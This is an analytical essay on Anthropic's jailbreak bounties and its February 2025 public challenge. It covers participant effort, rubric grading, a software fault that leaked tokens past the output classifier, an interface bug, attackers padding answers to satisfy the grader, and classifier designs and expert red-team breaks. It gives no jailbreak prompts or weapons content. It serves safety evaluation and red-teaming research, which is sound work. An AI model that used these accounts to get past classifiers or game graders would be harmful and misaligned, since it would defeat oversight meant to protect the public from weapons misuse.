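About 800 people applied, and Anthropic invited 405. The application form asked about their experience and included open-ended questions, and Claude 3 Opus, an earlier Anthropic model, scored the answers for effort, skill and ethics on a five-point scale. Most of those invited had jailbroken language models before, and some described themselves as full-time bounty hunters, while others were newcomers. Scoring for ethics makes sense when a company gives outsiders access to an unreleased system, but it also excluded some of the people the safeguard was meant to stop.

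Of the 405, Anthropic counted 183 as active, meaning that they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times. Someone could do that in an afternoon, so 183 is a generous count of the people who made a serious attempt. Participants submitted 113 reports over about two months. Anthropic and HackerOne set aside 17 as not applicable, another nine for attacking the wrong subject, and two more because the participant had sent a newer version, which left 85 for the detailed analysis.

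Nobody recorded the participants' hours, so Anthropic estimated them from its usage logs. It divided time into equal intervals and counted an interval as worked if the participant sent at least one query during it. With 30-minute intervals, for example, someone who sent queries at 10:05, 10:20 and 14:10 would be counted as working for one hour, because the queries fall in two intervals. To choose the interval length, Anthropic paid participants $50 each to report how many hours they had spent, and told them that the payment didn't depend on the answer. It then picked the length that best reproduced the totals from the 69 people who replied.

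The mean estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417, so the "over 3,000 hours" in Anthropic's summary corresponds to the low end of that range. If the active participants did all the work, the mean comes to about 26 hours each.

The interval is wide because Anthropic tested its method on respondents it had held back and found that estimates based on one part of the survey often missed the true total for the rest. To capture that total nine times in ten, it had to widen the interval to nearly the full range of its simulated totals. This correction accounts for the small sample but not for people who overstate their hours, so Anthropic warned that the estimate might be too high. Automated attacks made little difference, since leaving out queries sent too fast for a human changed the mean by less than 150 hours.

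### Grading against an unguarded model

As in the later demonstration, Anthropic took its standard for a harmful answer from a version of Claude without safeguards. The procedure had four stages:

1. The unguarded model answered each of the ten questions.
2. A language model turned those answers into a rubric, a checklist of the important points that they usually contained.
3. A grader, also a language model, counted how many of the points appeared in a participant's answer.
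4. Anthropic compared that count with the average count for the unguarded model's own answers.

An answer counted as a break on a question if it scored at least half as much as the average answer from the unguarded model. On one question with a 12-point rubric, five points were enough. A universal jailbreak had to pass on all ten questions. Anthropic kept the one-half threshold in its 2026 tests of a later system, which used eight questions.

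For most of the programme, participants could submit a report, learn which of their answers had passed but not the scores, and try once more. Anthropic argued, as it did about the demonstration, that this was more help than a real attacker would get. It also described the system's design to participants but didn't give them the model's weights. When a report passed on two or more questions, Anthropic retrieved the original conversation from its logs and graded it again.

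Anthropic paid more for reports that answered more questions, up to $15,000 per report. It paid out $95,000 in all, including almost $3,000 for the surveys. Only the top award went unclaimed, and many partial successes earned money.

### What the attackers achieved

By Anthropic's count, no report got answers at least half as detailed as the unguarded model's on all ten questions. Nine reports met that standard on more than six questions. Anthropic also applied a stricter test that required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, and no report met it on more than five.

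A real attacker could use different jailbreaks for different questions, so Anthropic also combined each participant's reports. On the stricter test, the most successful participant got answers to six of the ten questions.

Anthropic's written account gives the combined result only for the stricter test. Its 50-step model, based on the same participant, assumes at least half-detailed answers to everything. This may only be a cautious assumption, but if it describes what the participant actually obtained, one person covered all ten questions at half detail using more than one attack. That would be consistent with the claim, which concerned a single jailbreak, but the number of jailbreaks would matter little to someone trying to complete a long process.

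The questions also differed in difficulty. Only four reports passed on the hardest question at half detail, while more than 30 passed on the easiest. A list without the hardest few would have been much easier to complete, so the result depends on which ten questions Anthropic chose. Anthropic recommended that future tests use questions that a malicious user would need answered.

### A filter that refused 44% of ordinary traffic

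The prototype would have refused about 44% of ordinary conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's public chatbot. Anthropic acknowledged that hardly anyone would use such a product and that the prototype was expensive to run. Anthropic had set the thresholds to favour robustness because it wanted to find out whether this kind of defence could work at all.

The test therefore showed only that a very strict filter could withstand this group of attackers. A better-trained classifier can refuse fewer harmless requests without letting more harmful ones through, and Anthropic set out to build one, but the 4,720 hours of testing are weak evidence of how well that classifier would resist attack.

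### What the money rewarded

Participants earned the payment for a question once they reached half the unguarded model's detail, and earned nothing extra for going further. Anthropic listed this among the study's limitations and accepted that stronger incentives might have produced stronger attacks. The limitation matters most for the stricter test of fully matching the unguarded model. Participants had no financial reason to pass that test, and their feedback didn't show how close they were. The finding that no report fully matched the model on more than five questions therefore partly reflects where people stopped. Yet Anthropic relied on this test in its paper's abstract, writing that nobody extracted a similar level of detail on most of the questions. The result at half detail is better evidence because participants were trying to reach that level.

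According to Anthropic, the best reports mostly exploited the grader. Their answers earned points for general technical material related to the question but lacked the specifics someone would need to do harm. Anthropic reviewed examples by hand. One answer to the 12-point question scored eight points, well over the threshold, but the reviewers judged it less useful for the harmful task than an unguarded answer that scored ten.

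Anthropic's later analysis supports this reading. The company sent a random 10% of the bounty prompts to the model without any safeguards. Even then, only about 16% of them produced an answer that passed at half detail, probably because participants had altered the questions so much in trying to get past the classifiers.

Anthropic concluded that attackers target the weakest part of a system, which here "appeared to be the evaluation protocol". On this view the classifiers were more robust than one would conclude from the scores, because many of the apparent partial breaks were harmless. That is reasonable, but people spent some of the estimated 4,720 hours satisfying the checklist instead of looking for a real universal jailbreak, so the estimate overstates how hard they tested the classifiers. Anthropic acknowledged that the grader could also miss a dangerous answer that didn't match the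 rubric.

### The break that did not count

One report initially appeared to be a universal jailbreak, but Anthropic found a fault in the software that connected the output classifier to the model. The fault let the participant receive up to 128 more tokens, roughly a hundred words, after the classifier had flagged an answer as harmful. Anthropic attributed the success to this fault, left the report out of its count, and disclosed the decision in footnotes to its paper.

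There is a good case for the decision if the question is whether the classifiers can recognise harmful content. They did recognise it, but the surrounding software failed to act on the warning in time. Anthropic's paper is about a way to train classifiers, and a programming error in one test system is not evidence about that method. The error was also easier to correct than a blind spot in a classifier would be. Other participants were using the same system, so the leak may have contributed to some of their partial successes, in which case the published scores slightly understate what the classifiers could do.

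A real attacker, though, would have faced the whole system, could have used the fault, and would have had no reason to report how they got the answers. The participants also attacked the whole system, because Anthropic had invited them to find ways round its "safety measures" and had defined a universal jailbreak by what the model could be made to answer. On those terms, the report looks like a break. Anthropic narrowed the claim from the system to the classifiers after it had seen the result, and it both made the claim and judged whether it held.

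The bounty produced no universal jailbreak of the classifiers, but it did produce one apparent universal jailbreak of the system that contained them. In its public summary, Anthropic said that no participant had made the model answer all ten questions with a single jailbreak, and did not mention the fault. In the paper, it rightly concluded that developers should test the surrounding software as well as the classifiers. In February 2025 it opened a guarded model to new attacks, as Popper would have asked, and contestants broke it. In the *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, the standing scheme that followed, Anthropic asks for universal jailbreaks of "deployed systems", which seems to cover a fault of this kind.

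### The version the bounty did not test

Anthropic's improved classifiers needed little enough compute and refused few enough harmless requests to be practical. Anthropic built them from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model, and gave them many more examples of harmless content. It made one set with the bounty's rules and another with new rules that covered only chemical weapons. Here is how the three systems compare, using Anthropic's published figures.

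| | Prototype in the bounty | Improved, same rules | Improved, chemical weapons only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers built from | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| Refusals of ordinary Claude.ai traffic | About 44% | About 1.74% | 0.38 percentage points more than without classifiers |
| Test | 183 active red-teamers | A sample of the red-teamers' old prompts | About 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts |

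On the sample of old prompts, the attack success rate was about 14% for Claude with only its usual safety training and 0.5% with the prototype's two classifiers added. The improved version's rate was even lower. But people had written those prompts to attack the prototype, and Anthropic cautioned that the results might not be fully representative because nobody had designed attacks for the improved version. Some image classifiers on RobustBench had similarly lost accuracy once someone adapted an attack to them.

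Anthropic tested the chemical-weapons version on prompts that a program had assembled from known jailbreaks and from attacks designed to get past classifiers. The prompts succeeded 86% of the time without the classifiers and 4.4% of the time with them. No single way of altering the questions worked on all ten, which Anthropic took as a sign that the system also resisted universal jailbreaks. Some of the prompts used methods that Anthropic had kept out of the training data, which makes the test harder. However, Anthropic set the classifiers' thresholds to catch the most prompts in its own collection of jailbreaks. If the test used the same prompts, the 4.4% somewhat understates the success rate, though the effect is probably small because there were only two thresholds to adjust.

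The low refusal rate is also an average over all kinds of conversation. The classifiers wrongly blocked about 26% of a set of graduate-level chemistry questions, compared with 1.5% of an easier set. Anthropic expected larger classifiers to reduce this difference.

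## The public demonstration that was broken in February 2025

On 3 February 2025, the day it announced the results of its invitation-only bounty, Anthropic put a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet online and invited anyone to break it. This time the questions covered only chemical weapons. The demonstration had eight levels, each with one forbidden question, and a participant who got a detailed enough answer moved on to the next. Anthropic wanted to know whether a single universal jailbreak could get through all eight.

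The first participants to advance did so without jailbreaking the model. VentureBeat reported on the opening day that a bug in the interface let some participants, including a prolific jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator, move up through the levels. The 2024 bounty also had a fault in the software around the classifiers.

Anthropic offered no prize at first, and some people objected. TechRadar's *Anthropic has a new security system it says can stop almost all AI jailbreaks* quotes a Twitter user who accused the company of "having the community do your work for you with no reward". On 5 February Anthropic promised $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do it with a universal jailbreak.

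Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, so a five-day demonstration would have left Anthropic with a second unclaimed prize. Four participants passed them all on the sixth and seventh days. On 9 February, the Anthropic researcher Jan Leike posted that someone had broken through every level after about 300,000 messages and 3,700 hours of collective effort, but that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak (The Decoder, 2025). Someone found one before the demonstration closed the next day.

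Valen Tagliabue, the first to finish, won the $10,000. Altynbek Ismailov and Salia Asanova, who worked as a team, won the $20,000. Anthropic also paid Hunter Senft-Grupp and Andres Aldana, who had passed every level but qualified for neither prize. It paid $55,000 in all, so those two received $25,000 between them.

Anthropic's headline figures are 339 participants, more than 300,000 chat interactions and about 3,700 hours, but the 339 are only the people who passed at least one question. In a footnote, Anthropic gives the totals for everyone who tried as 13,960 people, more than 800,000 chats and over 10,000 hours. The roughly 2% who passed a question spent about 11 hours each on average, and the others about half an hour.

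The winners worked far longer. According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), each spent at least an estimated 33 hours, and the average was 50, or about seven hours a day for a week. The four winning entries took about 200 hours in total, or 5% of the 3,700, and the prizes came to roughly $275 an hour.

### One universal jailbreak, or two, or four

Of the four successes, Anthropic judged Ismailov and Asanova's to be universal. It called Senft-Grupp's borderline, because he had to supply parts of the answer himself to pass the last question and change his approach substantially for some others. Tagliabue and Aldana got detailed answers to all eight questions, but Anthropic decided that their jailbreaks did not meet the contest's criteria for universality. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, these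 two used several separate jailbreaks.

The objection to supplying part of the answer is sound, since a person who needs the model's help doesn't know the answer. The objection to changing the approach is harder to apply. HackerOne, which helped run the contest, describes a universal jailbreak as a single input that works consistently, so almost any adjustment between questions would rule one out. Anthropic's paper defines it as a prompting approach that works reliably on "the vast majority" of questions in a domain. Under that definition, a method that handled seven questions and needed help with the eighth might qualify. Even the winning universal method didn't work on every question right away, since every winner needed at least three more hours of active work on the last question after answering the other seven. Anthropic had to decide how much adjustment was too much, and it did so while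 looking at the entries.

The distinction matters because a strategy that works on eight questions will probably work on a ninth, whereas eight separate jailbreaks are weak evidence about the ninth. But the person who found eight can look for another. At the winners' average pace of about six hours a question, two dozen answers would take about 150 hours, which fits within the weeks or months that Anthropic expects a weapons project to need. Later questions might go faster or slower, but this rough estimate suggests that a skilled and patient attacker could succeed without a universal jailbreak.

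Anthropic has counted the successes in different ways. In its 2025 safeguards report, it cited the hours that all four winners spent as evidence that universal jailbreaks are hard to find. In January 2026, it said that participants in the contest had found one universal jailbreak.

The count affects more than prize money. When Anthropic deployed classifiers of this kind in 2025, it stated that these measures "do not aim" to defend against non-universal jailbreaks. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, defines a non-universal jailbreak as one that works for only one or a few prompts. Each of the separate jailbreaks that Tagliabue and Aldana used fits that definition, but they still got answers to everything on the list.

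The same question came up in June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The programmer Simon Willison noted that Anthropic described the jailbreak behind the order as "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" (Willison, 2026). Anthropic had accepted in its 2025 safeguards report that universality is a matter of degree, and in 2026 it published a draft framework for rating the severity of jailbreaks. A graded scale would have suited the four results of February 2025 better than a yes-or-no judgment.

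### How much the answers gave away

As in 2024, the grader used a rubric. Anthropic later published the average scores for each question. The last column here is the passing score divided by the unguarded model's average.

| Question | Passing score | Average of answers that passed | Average of unguarded model | Passing score as share of unguarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4.2 | 6.8 | 59% |
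| 2 | 4 | 4.8 | 4.4 | 91% |
| 3 | 3 | 3.2 | 4.6 | 65% |
| 4 | 6 | 6.2 | 8.25 | 73% |
| 5 | 5 | 5.1 | 8.6 | 58% |
| 6 | 4 | 6.0 | 9.6 | 42% |
| 7 | 4 | 4.2 | 6.5 | 62% |
| 8 | 5 | 5.0 | 7.2 | 69% |

In the 2024 bounty, the pass mark was half the unguarded score. In this demonstration it was higher than half on every question except the sixth, so lenient marking cannot explain the break. Anthropic took the scores as a sign that jailbreaks make the model somewhat less capable, since the unguarded scores were "consistently much higher". On the second question, however, the answers that passed scored better than the unguarded ones.

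The scores are weak evidence on this point. On six of the eight questions, the average passing answer was within 0.2 points of the pass mark, as one would expect if people moved on as soon as they passed. Anthropic acknowledged that this probably explains much of the gap.

Anthropic later tested the idea more directly by trying two attacks like those that had worked on these early classifiers and measuring how well Claude Opus 4 then answered GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under the other. Guessing would score about 25%, so the first attack removed most of the model's advantage over guessing and the second about half. Some jailbreaks evidently damage the model much less than others, and attackers can look for those.

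### Errors by the grader

The grader refused most often on the fourth question, where it declined to mark about 10% of submissions. Anthropic reviewed those refusals and found that about 1% of them, or about one in a thousand submissions on that question, would have passed if an unguarded model had graded them after an extra step to decode disguised answers.

Anthropic fixed the errors during its analysis and re-graded the entries of the two participants who had passed question seven but not question eight, the only people a wrong verdict could plausibly have kept from finishing. The number of finishers stayed at four.

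A refusal to grade can only hurt the participant. Anthropic published no estimate of the opposite error, passing answers that contained nothing dangerous, although it had blamed this error for most of the high scores in 2024. The higher pass marks would have made padding less effective, but it's unclear by how much.

### Easier than real misuse, and harder

Contestants relied on the grader's instant verdicts, which were the first of Anthropic's two reasons for calling its test easier than real misuse. On the sixth question, participants who succeeded needed at least 40 rounds of grading. A malicious user can see when a classifier has cut an answer off, but gets no verdict on whether an answer that got through is correct and complete. This is a serious handicap for the untrained person Anthropic worries about most, though it matters less to someone who knows enough chemistry to judge the answer.

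The strength of Anthropic's other reason, that it had frozen the classifiers for the week, depends on how well it can repair them in normal service. The 2025 safeguards report has some figures on this. Anthropic took about 16,000 prompts from its earlier red-teaming and split them by date. It had a language model write variations on the attacks in the first half, trained a classifier on them, and tested it on the second half. The attack success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%. Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it another one or two hours, although getting it into service could take days. Wrongful refusals on a set of graduate-level biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%.

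That is impressively fast, and a company that can do it should be able to block a jailbreak it knows about. The test is weaker evidence about new jailbreaks, because both halves of the data came from the same group of attackers, who probably kept using similar methods. Anthropic also has to learn of a jailbreak before it can respond, and malicious users would not report their successes as the contestants did. But Anthropic could look for accounts that repeatedly trigger the classifiers, and someone who needs 33 hours to get through would probably trigger them many times.

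Features besides the closing date also made the contest harder than real misuse. Participants had to take the questions in order, so anyone stuck on the third never got to try the seventh, though a real attacker might not need the hardest answers. Prizes went only to the first to finish, so once Tagliabue had passed all eight levels, no announced reward remained for anyone without a universal jailbreak.

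The result also doesn't apply directly to the product. Anthropic warned that the classifiers it later deployed might be less robust because they were smaller than those in the contest and tuned to refuse fewer harmless requests. It also expected attackers to adapt, since few had faced a model guarded by classifiers before.

### Why the two contests ended differently

Six months separated the call for applicants to the 2024 bounty from the public demonstration, and nearly every condition changed in between.

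| | 2024 bounty | February 2025 demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers | Prototype, refusing about 44% of ordinary traffic | Later version, for chemical weapons only |
| Questions | Ten, on several kinds of weapon | Eight, on chemical weapons |
| Entry | 405 people, by invitation | Anyone; 13,960 tried |
| Duration | About two months | Seven days |
| Feedback | One retry per report for most of the programme | Immediate verdicts, with repeated tries |
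| Estimated hours | 4,720 | 3,700 by those who passed a question; over 10,000 by everyone |
| Top prize | $15,000 | $20,000 |
| Universal jailbreaks | None counted | One, and one borderline |

Total effort in 2025 was similar to that in 2024 by the narrower 2025 count and perhaps twice as large by the wider one. Both comparisons are inexact because Anthropic defined an active participant by the number of queries and blocks in 2024 and by success on at least one question in 2025.

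The difference between the classifiers is an obvious explanation. The prototype was very strict and left attackers little room, while the later version was probably the improved, far more permissive one from Anthropic's paper. However, the improved method had done better on the 2024 participants' old prompts, though they had written those prompts to beat the prototype.

Feedback is at least as plausible an explanation, since nobody could have gone through 40 rounds of grading on one question under the 2024 rules. Open entry may also have mattered. Success depended on a few people with rare skill and a free week, and a crowd of 14,000 is more likely to include them than a group of 405, even one chosen for experience.

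The questions may have been easier, since difficulty had varied widely even within the 2024 list. The 2025 participants could also read Anthropic's paper, which describes the earlier system and the strategies people had tried against it.

It is not possible to separate these explanations using the data, because all the conditions changed together and Anthropic ran each contest once. To isolate the effect of the classifiers, Anthropic would have had to test both versions with comparable attackers, the same questions and the same feedback. Even then, one universal jailbreak against none is a difference of a single event. If Ismailov and Asanova had not taken part, Anthropic would have reported a borderline case and no clear universal jailbreak.

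The difference between the contests is also smaller if one ignores how many jailbreaks each person used. If the best participant in 2024 got at least half-detailed answers to all ten questions, as Anthropic assumed in its model, that person had already done roughly what Anthropic paid Tagliabue $10,000 for doing in 2025.

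## Anthropic's 2025 bounties and the breaks found outside them

In May 2025, three months after contestants broke the public demonstration, Anthropic (2025) ran another invitation-only bounty, again with HackerOne. Participants tested an updated, unreleased set of classifiers guarding Claude 3.7 Sonnet and could earn up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak on CBRN topics. Anthropic first invited researchers from the 2024 bounty and also took applications from others until the bounty closed on 18 May.

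The classifiers were part of a set of protections that Anthropic calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). The company's release rules require these protections for models that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain or make CBRN weapons. Anthropic could not rule this out for its next model, Claude Opus 4, so it released the model under ASL-3 later that month. On 22 May it moved the participants to an ongoing bounty on Opus 4. The rules also require evidence from red-teaming, and Anthropic cited the bounty as part of that evidence, so the outsiders' results were now relevant to a release.

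Anthropic published little about those results at the time. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) mentions "a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks" from the bounty and other red-teaming, and says the company had found remedies for them. The safeguards report from the same month mentions "several" methods, most of which produced much worse answers than an unguarded model would give. Neither document gives a count.

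In the safeguards report, Anthropic replayed the successful attacks from its earlier bounty against two systems. The older system, which had survived thousands of hours of red-teaming without a universal jailbreak, blocked 93.1% of them, and the system intended for release blocked 98.3%. The newer classifiers looked stronger on this test, but red-teamers who could adapt to them did much better than the replayed attacks.

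### Counting breaks instead of winners

In January 2026 Anthropic published a paper on a system it calls Constitutional Classifiers++, with figures for four red-teaming campaigns, each against a different classifier design. The earliest campaign probably included the May 2025 bounty, because it also used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the top prizes across the campaigns started at $25,000. If so, the "small number" of jailbreaks reported earlier grew to 13 serious ones, unless Anthropic's earlier count had left out those that gave poor answers.

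In every campaign, participants tried to find one strategy that worked on all eight CBRN questions. As in 2024, an answer passed if it scored at least half as high as the unguarded model's. Anthropic counted an attack as high-risk if it passed on at least six questions and universal if it passed on all eight. The 2024 bounty officially had no universal jailbreak, but nine reports passed on at least seven of its ten questions, so it would have had up to nine high-risk breaks by a similar standard.

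The defences developed as follows:

- The oldest design used separate input and output classifiers, as in the earlier contests.
- The exchange classifier reads the answer together with the question while the model is still writing. It cost about 50% more to run.
- The two-stage cascade cuts that cost. A small classifier reads everything and passes about 10% of the traffic to a larger one, which decides whether to block. A false alarm at the first stage only costs a second look, so Anthropic could make that stage very suspicious.
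- The production system replaces the small classifier with a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the numbers that Claude computes internally as it writes. The probe is almost free because Claude has already done that computation. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's.

| System | Model guarded | High-risk breaks | Queries | Breaks per 1,000 queries | Time to find | Universal breaks in the campaign | Refusals of ordinary traffic |
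|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 27 hours on average for the universal breaks | 4 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 100 hours for the universal break | 1 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 33 hours on average for high-risk breaks | None with detail similar to an unguarded model's | 0.036% |
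| Production system | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 30 hours for the only high-risk break | None | 0.050% |

The 2024 prototype refused about 44% of ordinary requests. All four systems refused fewer than 0.1%, so any robustness they had did not come from blocking nearly everything.

The fifth column is the discovery rate, which Anthropic chose as its main measure because some campaigns were attacked much more than others. The oldest design faced more than three times as many queries as the production system, and would probably have been broken more often even if the two were equally strong. The other measures depend even more on volume. For instance, the fastest of 13 breaks will usually have taken less time than a lone break. Anthropic notes that the production system had the longest minimum time to a break, 30 hours, but that is weak evidence of strength because the system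 was broken only once.

A rate also uses more of the results. If designs are judged only on whether anyone found a universal jailbreak, the oldest design and the exchange classifier both failed, although one had four universal breaks and the other had one. The four campaigns produced 21 high-risk breaks but only five that Anthropic counted as universal, so the broader category gives more data to compare.

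The times in the table come only from people who succeeded, so the averages understate how much effort a break took overall. In the production campaign, the successful attacker needed 30 hours, but Anthropic estimated from its logs that all participants together spent 1,736 hours.

The best-supported result is that the three newer designs were harder to break than the oldest one. Together they had eight high-risk breaks in 993,000 queries, compared with about 19 expected at the oldest design's rate. The order among the newer three is much less certain, since one more break in the production campaign would have raised its rate to 0.0101 per thousand queries, the worst of the three. The comparison with the oldest design also assumes that the campaigns were otherwise alike, which they were not.

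### What changed between campaigns

The protected model changed from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4 and then to Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic doubted that the first change mattered much, because it had found in earlier work that robustness depends mainly on the classifiers. That seems reasonable, though each model also has its own refusal training.

Starting with the two-stage cascade, Anthropic also changed the contest itself:

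- It replaced four of the eight questions, and gave participants the old questions and checklists to practise on.
- It raised the top prize to $35,000, paid more for universal jailbreaks and paid less for attacks that worked on fewer questions.
- It multiplied the payment by 1.05 for each answer that reached 75% of the unguarded model's detail.
- It gave participants free access to the guarded model, where it had previously given them credits to spend.
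- It stressed in its definition of a universal jailbreak that answers had to be detailed and usable, and required participants to document how they developed each attack and estimate their hours.

Several of these changes improved the test. The payment for 75% detail addressed a weakness of the 2024 bounty, which paid nothing extra for going beyond half. Practice questions probably helped people find good attacks sooner, and Anthropic reported that the questions also improved the quality of submissions.

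But each change could also have altered the discovery rate even if the defence stayed the same. The new questions may have been harder or easier. The new payments made an attack that passed on six questions less valuable, so someone who found one had less reason to submit it, although it would have counted as high-risk. Free access may have encouraged people to send more queries that were unlikely to work, which would lower the number of breaks per query even if the total number of breaks stayed the same.

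Queries are an uneven measure of effort, because an attacker who runs a script for an afternoon can send more of them than a careful attacker sends in a month. The production campaign's 198,000 queries in 1,736 hours come to about 114 an hour. Few people can think up new attacks that fast, so many of the queries must have been small variations or the output of scripts. Breaks per hour might have been a better measure, but the paper gives total hours only for the production system. Those hours are also not quite comparable with the 4,720 hours of the 2024 bounty, because Anthropic divided the logs into five-minute intervals this time, and the choice of interval affects the estimate.

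Anthropic also limited its count to queries from users whose queries the classifiers had refused more than 5% of the time, to leave out people who were using the bounty's access for something else. For example, if a user sent 1,000 queries, they would count only if the classifiers had refused more than 50 of them.

The filter makes sense, since counting ordinary chat would make every system look harder to break, but it also lets the classifier being tested affect how many queries count toward its own score. A classifier that blocks more of each attacker's attempts puts more people over the 5% line, which adds queries and lowers the rate. A skilled attacker who rarely triggers the classifiers might not be counted at all. Anthropic did not publish the rates without the filter, so it is hard to tell how much this matters.

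### Experts who did not enter the bounty

No participant in the bounty campaign against the two-stage cascade found a single jailbreak that answered all eight questions with detail similar to an unguarded model's. According to a footnote in the paper, expert red-teamers working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for the same system, though they needed "substantial effort and automated tools". This footnote is the paper's most important evidence about the limits of a bounty.

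Here the defence stayed the same and only the attackers differed, which makes the comparison cleaner than any between campaigns. The experts found at least one universal jailbreak for the cascade, which bounty participants had failed to do in 569,000 queries. The footnote omits how many hours the experts spent, who they were and how many jailbreaks they found, so the bounty's result could still mean that such jailbreaks take a lot of effort to find.

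Anthropic wrote in its public summary that no red-teamer had yet discovered a universal jailbreak for the production system. This claim is narrower than it may sound, and Anthropic did not mention there what the experts had done to the cascade. Both systems use a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 as their second stage, but the production system adds a probe. An attack on the cascade might therefore work on the production system with some adaptation, or the probe might stop it. The paper reports no expert attack on the production system that would settle this.

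By Anthropic's count, its 2024 bounty had already ended with no universal jailbreaks, although CNAS described the January 2026 result as the first time the company's defences had achieved this. The 2026 result was an advance because a system with a very low refusal rate and running costs low enough for practical use had now withstood such a campaign.

The paper credits the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the research organisation FAR.AI with red-teaming various versions of the system. It does not attribute the cascade's universal jailbreaks to any of them, but the two government bodies had already found universal jailbreaks in other versions. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes their work on several versions of the classifiers, before and after release. Anthropic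 redesigned the safeguard's structure in response to one of their universal jailbreaks, because fixing that weakness alone would not have been enough.

These testers had much more help than bounty participants. Anthropic gave them unguarded versions of its models, so they could develop an attack on the model alone and then adapt it to the classifiers. They could see the classifiers' scores, so they could tell whether a failed attempt had come close. They also received descriptions of the safeguard's design, a record of known weaknesses and the detailed content policy, and at critical times they were in daily contact with Anthropic's engineers. The AI Security Institute's staff include specialists in adversarial machine learning, the field that studies such attacks.

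A malicious outsider would have almost none of this, so a typical attacker may be able to do less than the government teams' breaks suggest. Those breaks are still good evidence about whether a weakness exists. Anthropic sees bounties and expert testing as complementary, since bounties produce many varied reports and expert teams find subtler problems that require deep technical knowledge.

In his December 2025 talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies, who works on jailbreaks at AISI, said that his team had broken every model it had tried to test, though the time it took had increased sharply (Davies, 2025). One model took about 10 minutes to break with a public attack the team already knew, while a model released six months later took more than seven hours. Davies called time a "pretty rough metric" and did not name the two models.

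He attributed the improvement mainly to deliberate work by developers, including separate classifiers, since more capable models were only slightly harder to break. The protection was also narrow: on one model, his team needed about five hours to break the safeguards for requests related to biological misuse, and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. A bounty limited to weapons questions therefore provides little evidence of how the same model handles anything else.

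In February 2026, according to CNAS, AISI developed a more powerful way of attacking closed models, whose weights outsiders cannot see.

### Whether expert breaks matter to the claim

Anthropic can reply that it designed the ASL-3 protections to stop individuals or groups with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. If specialists need a great deal of work and custom software to find a universal jailbreak, that does not show that less skilled attackers could find one. By this argument, the right test would recruit attackers of roughly that skill, and the bounty, which used experienced jailbreakers, was already harder than the claim required.

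The reply is only partly convincing, because once someone discovers a jailbreak, anyone who receives the instructions can use it. Anthropic accepts this in its own analysis, which treats an unskilled person using a universal jailbreak that someone else made public as the most important threat, and also considers the sale of jailbreaks on black markets. So the skill needed to find a jailbreak protects the public only if its discoverers keep it private, or if Anthropic learns of it and repairs the system quickly.

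Even a jailbreak that spreads may not be useful. In May 2025 Anthropic tested this with 24 people who had a science or technical background but no experience in biology. They had up to 16 hours over two to three days to write a plan for acquiring an infectious virus, and biosecurity specialists graded the plans. Eight people had only internet search, and eight had search and an unguarded model. The other eight had a guarded model and a tool that applied an expert red-teamer's jailbreak, so this last group needed no skill in attacking models.

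The group with the unguarded model did significantly better than the other two. The group with the jailbreak did about as well as the group with only the internet. Because of technical problems, the jailbreak group had three days to finish while the others had two. The extra day should have helped, so its poor result is stronger evidence that the jailbreak gave little benefit. But with eight people in each group, a modest benefit could easily have gone unnoticed. Anthropic warned against assuming that other jailbreaks would be as useless, and the two attacks it later tried on science questions differed greatly in how much they damaged the model's answers.

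Anthropic also made a rough prediction that a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. This is more realistic than claiming that none exists, since it allows for breaks and relies on finding and fixing them. A bounty can support part of this claim by showing how hard breaks are to find. It provides less evidence of how soon the company would notice an unreported break, which depends on monitoring.

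In the same report, Anthropic recognised jailbreaks caused by failures in the surrounding software as legitimate vulnerabilities, whereas in the 2024 bounty it had left out a jailbreak that relied on a software fault. It said that if its output classifiers went down and this led the model to answer harmful requests, it would regard this as somewhat worse than a period when a universal jailbreak was available. It expected such events to be rare.

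In August 2026, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic had not run its biological-weapons classifiers on contractor traffic for 11 months. The figure came from Anthropic's own risk report. Contractors are a much smaller group than the public, and a missing filter does not mean that any of them asked for forbidden help. But red-teamers in a bounty attack the classifiers on the version of the model that Anthropic gives them, so failed attacks there could not have revealed that the classifiers were off elsewhere.

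## Bounties whose results stay private

Anthropic eventually published how often people broke its classifiers. OpenAI has run similar bounties since July 2025, but there seems to be no public record of their results.

The first of these bounties, which OpenAI announced in *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), covered ChatGPT agent, a version of the chatbot that can browse websites and carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first entrant to find a single prompt that, in a new conversation, got answers to all ten of its biology and chemistry questions, and $10,000 to the first team to get all ten answers with several prompts. It might also pay smaller sums for partial successes. Applicants described their track record and wrote a 150-word plan, and OpenAI chose whom to admit. Everyone it accepted signed a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) covering all prompts, answers, findings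 and communications.

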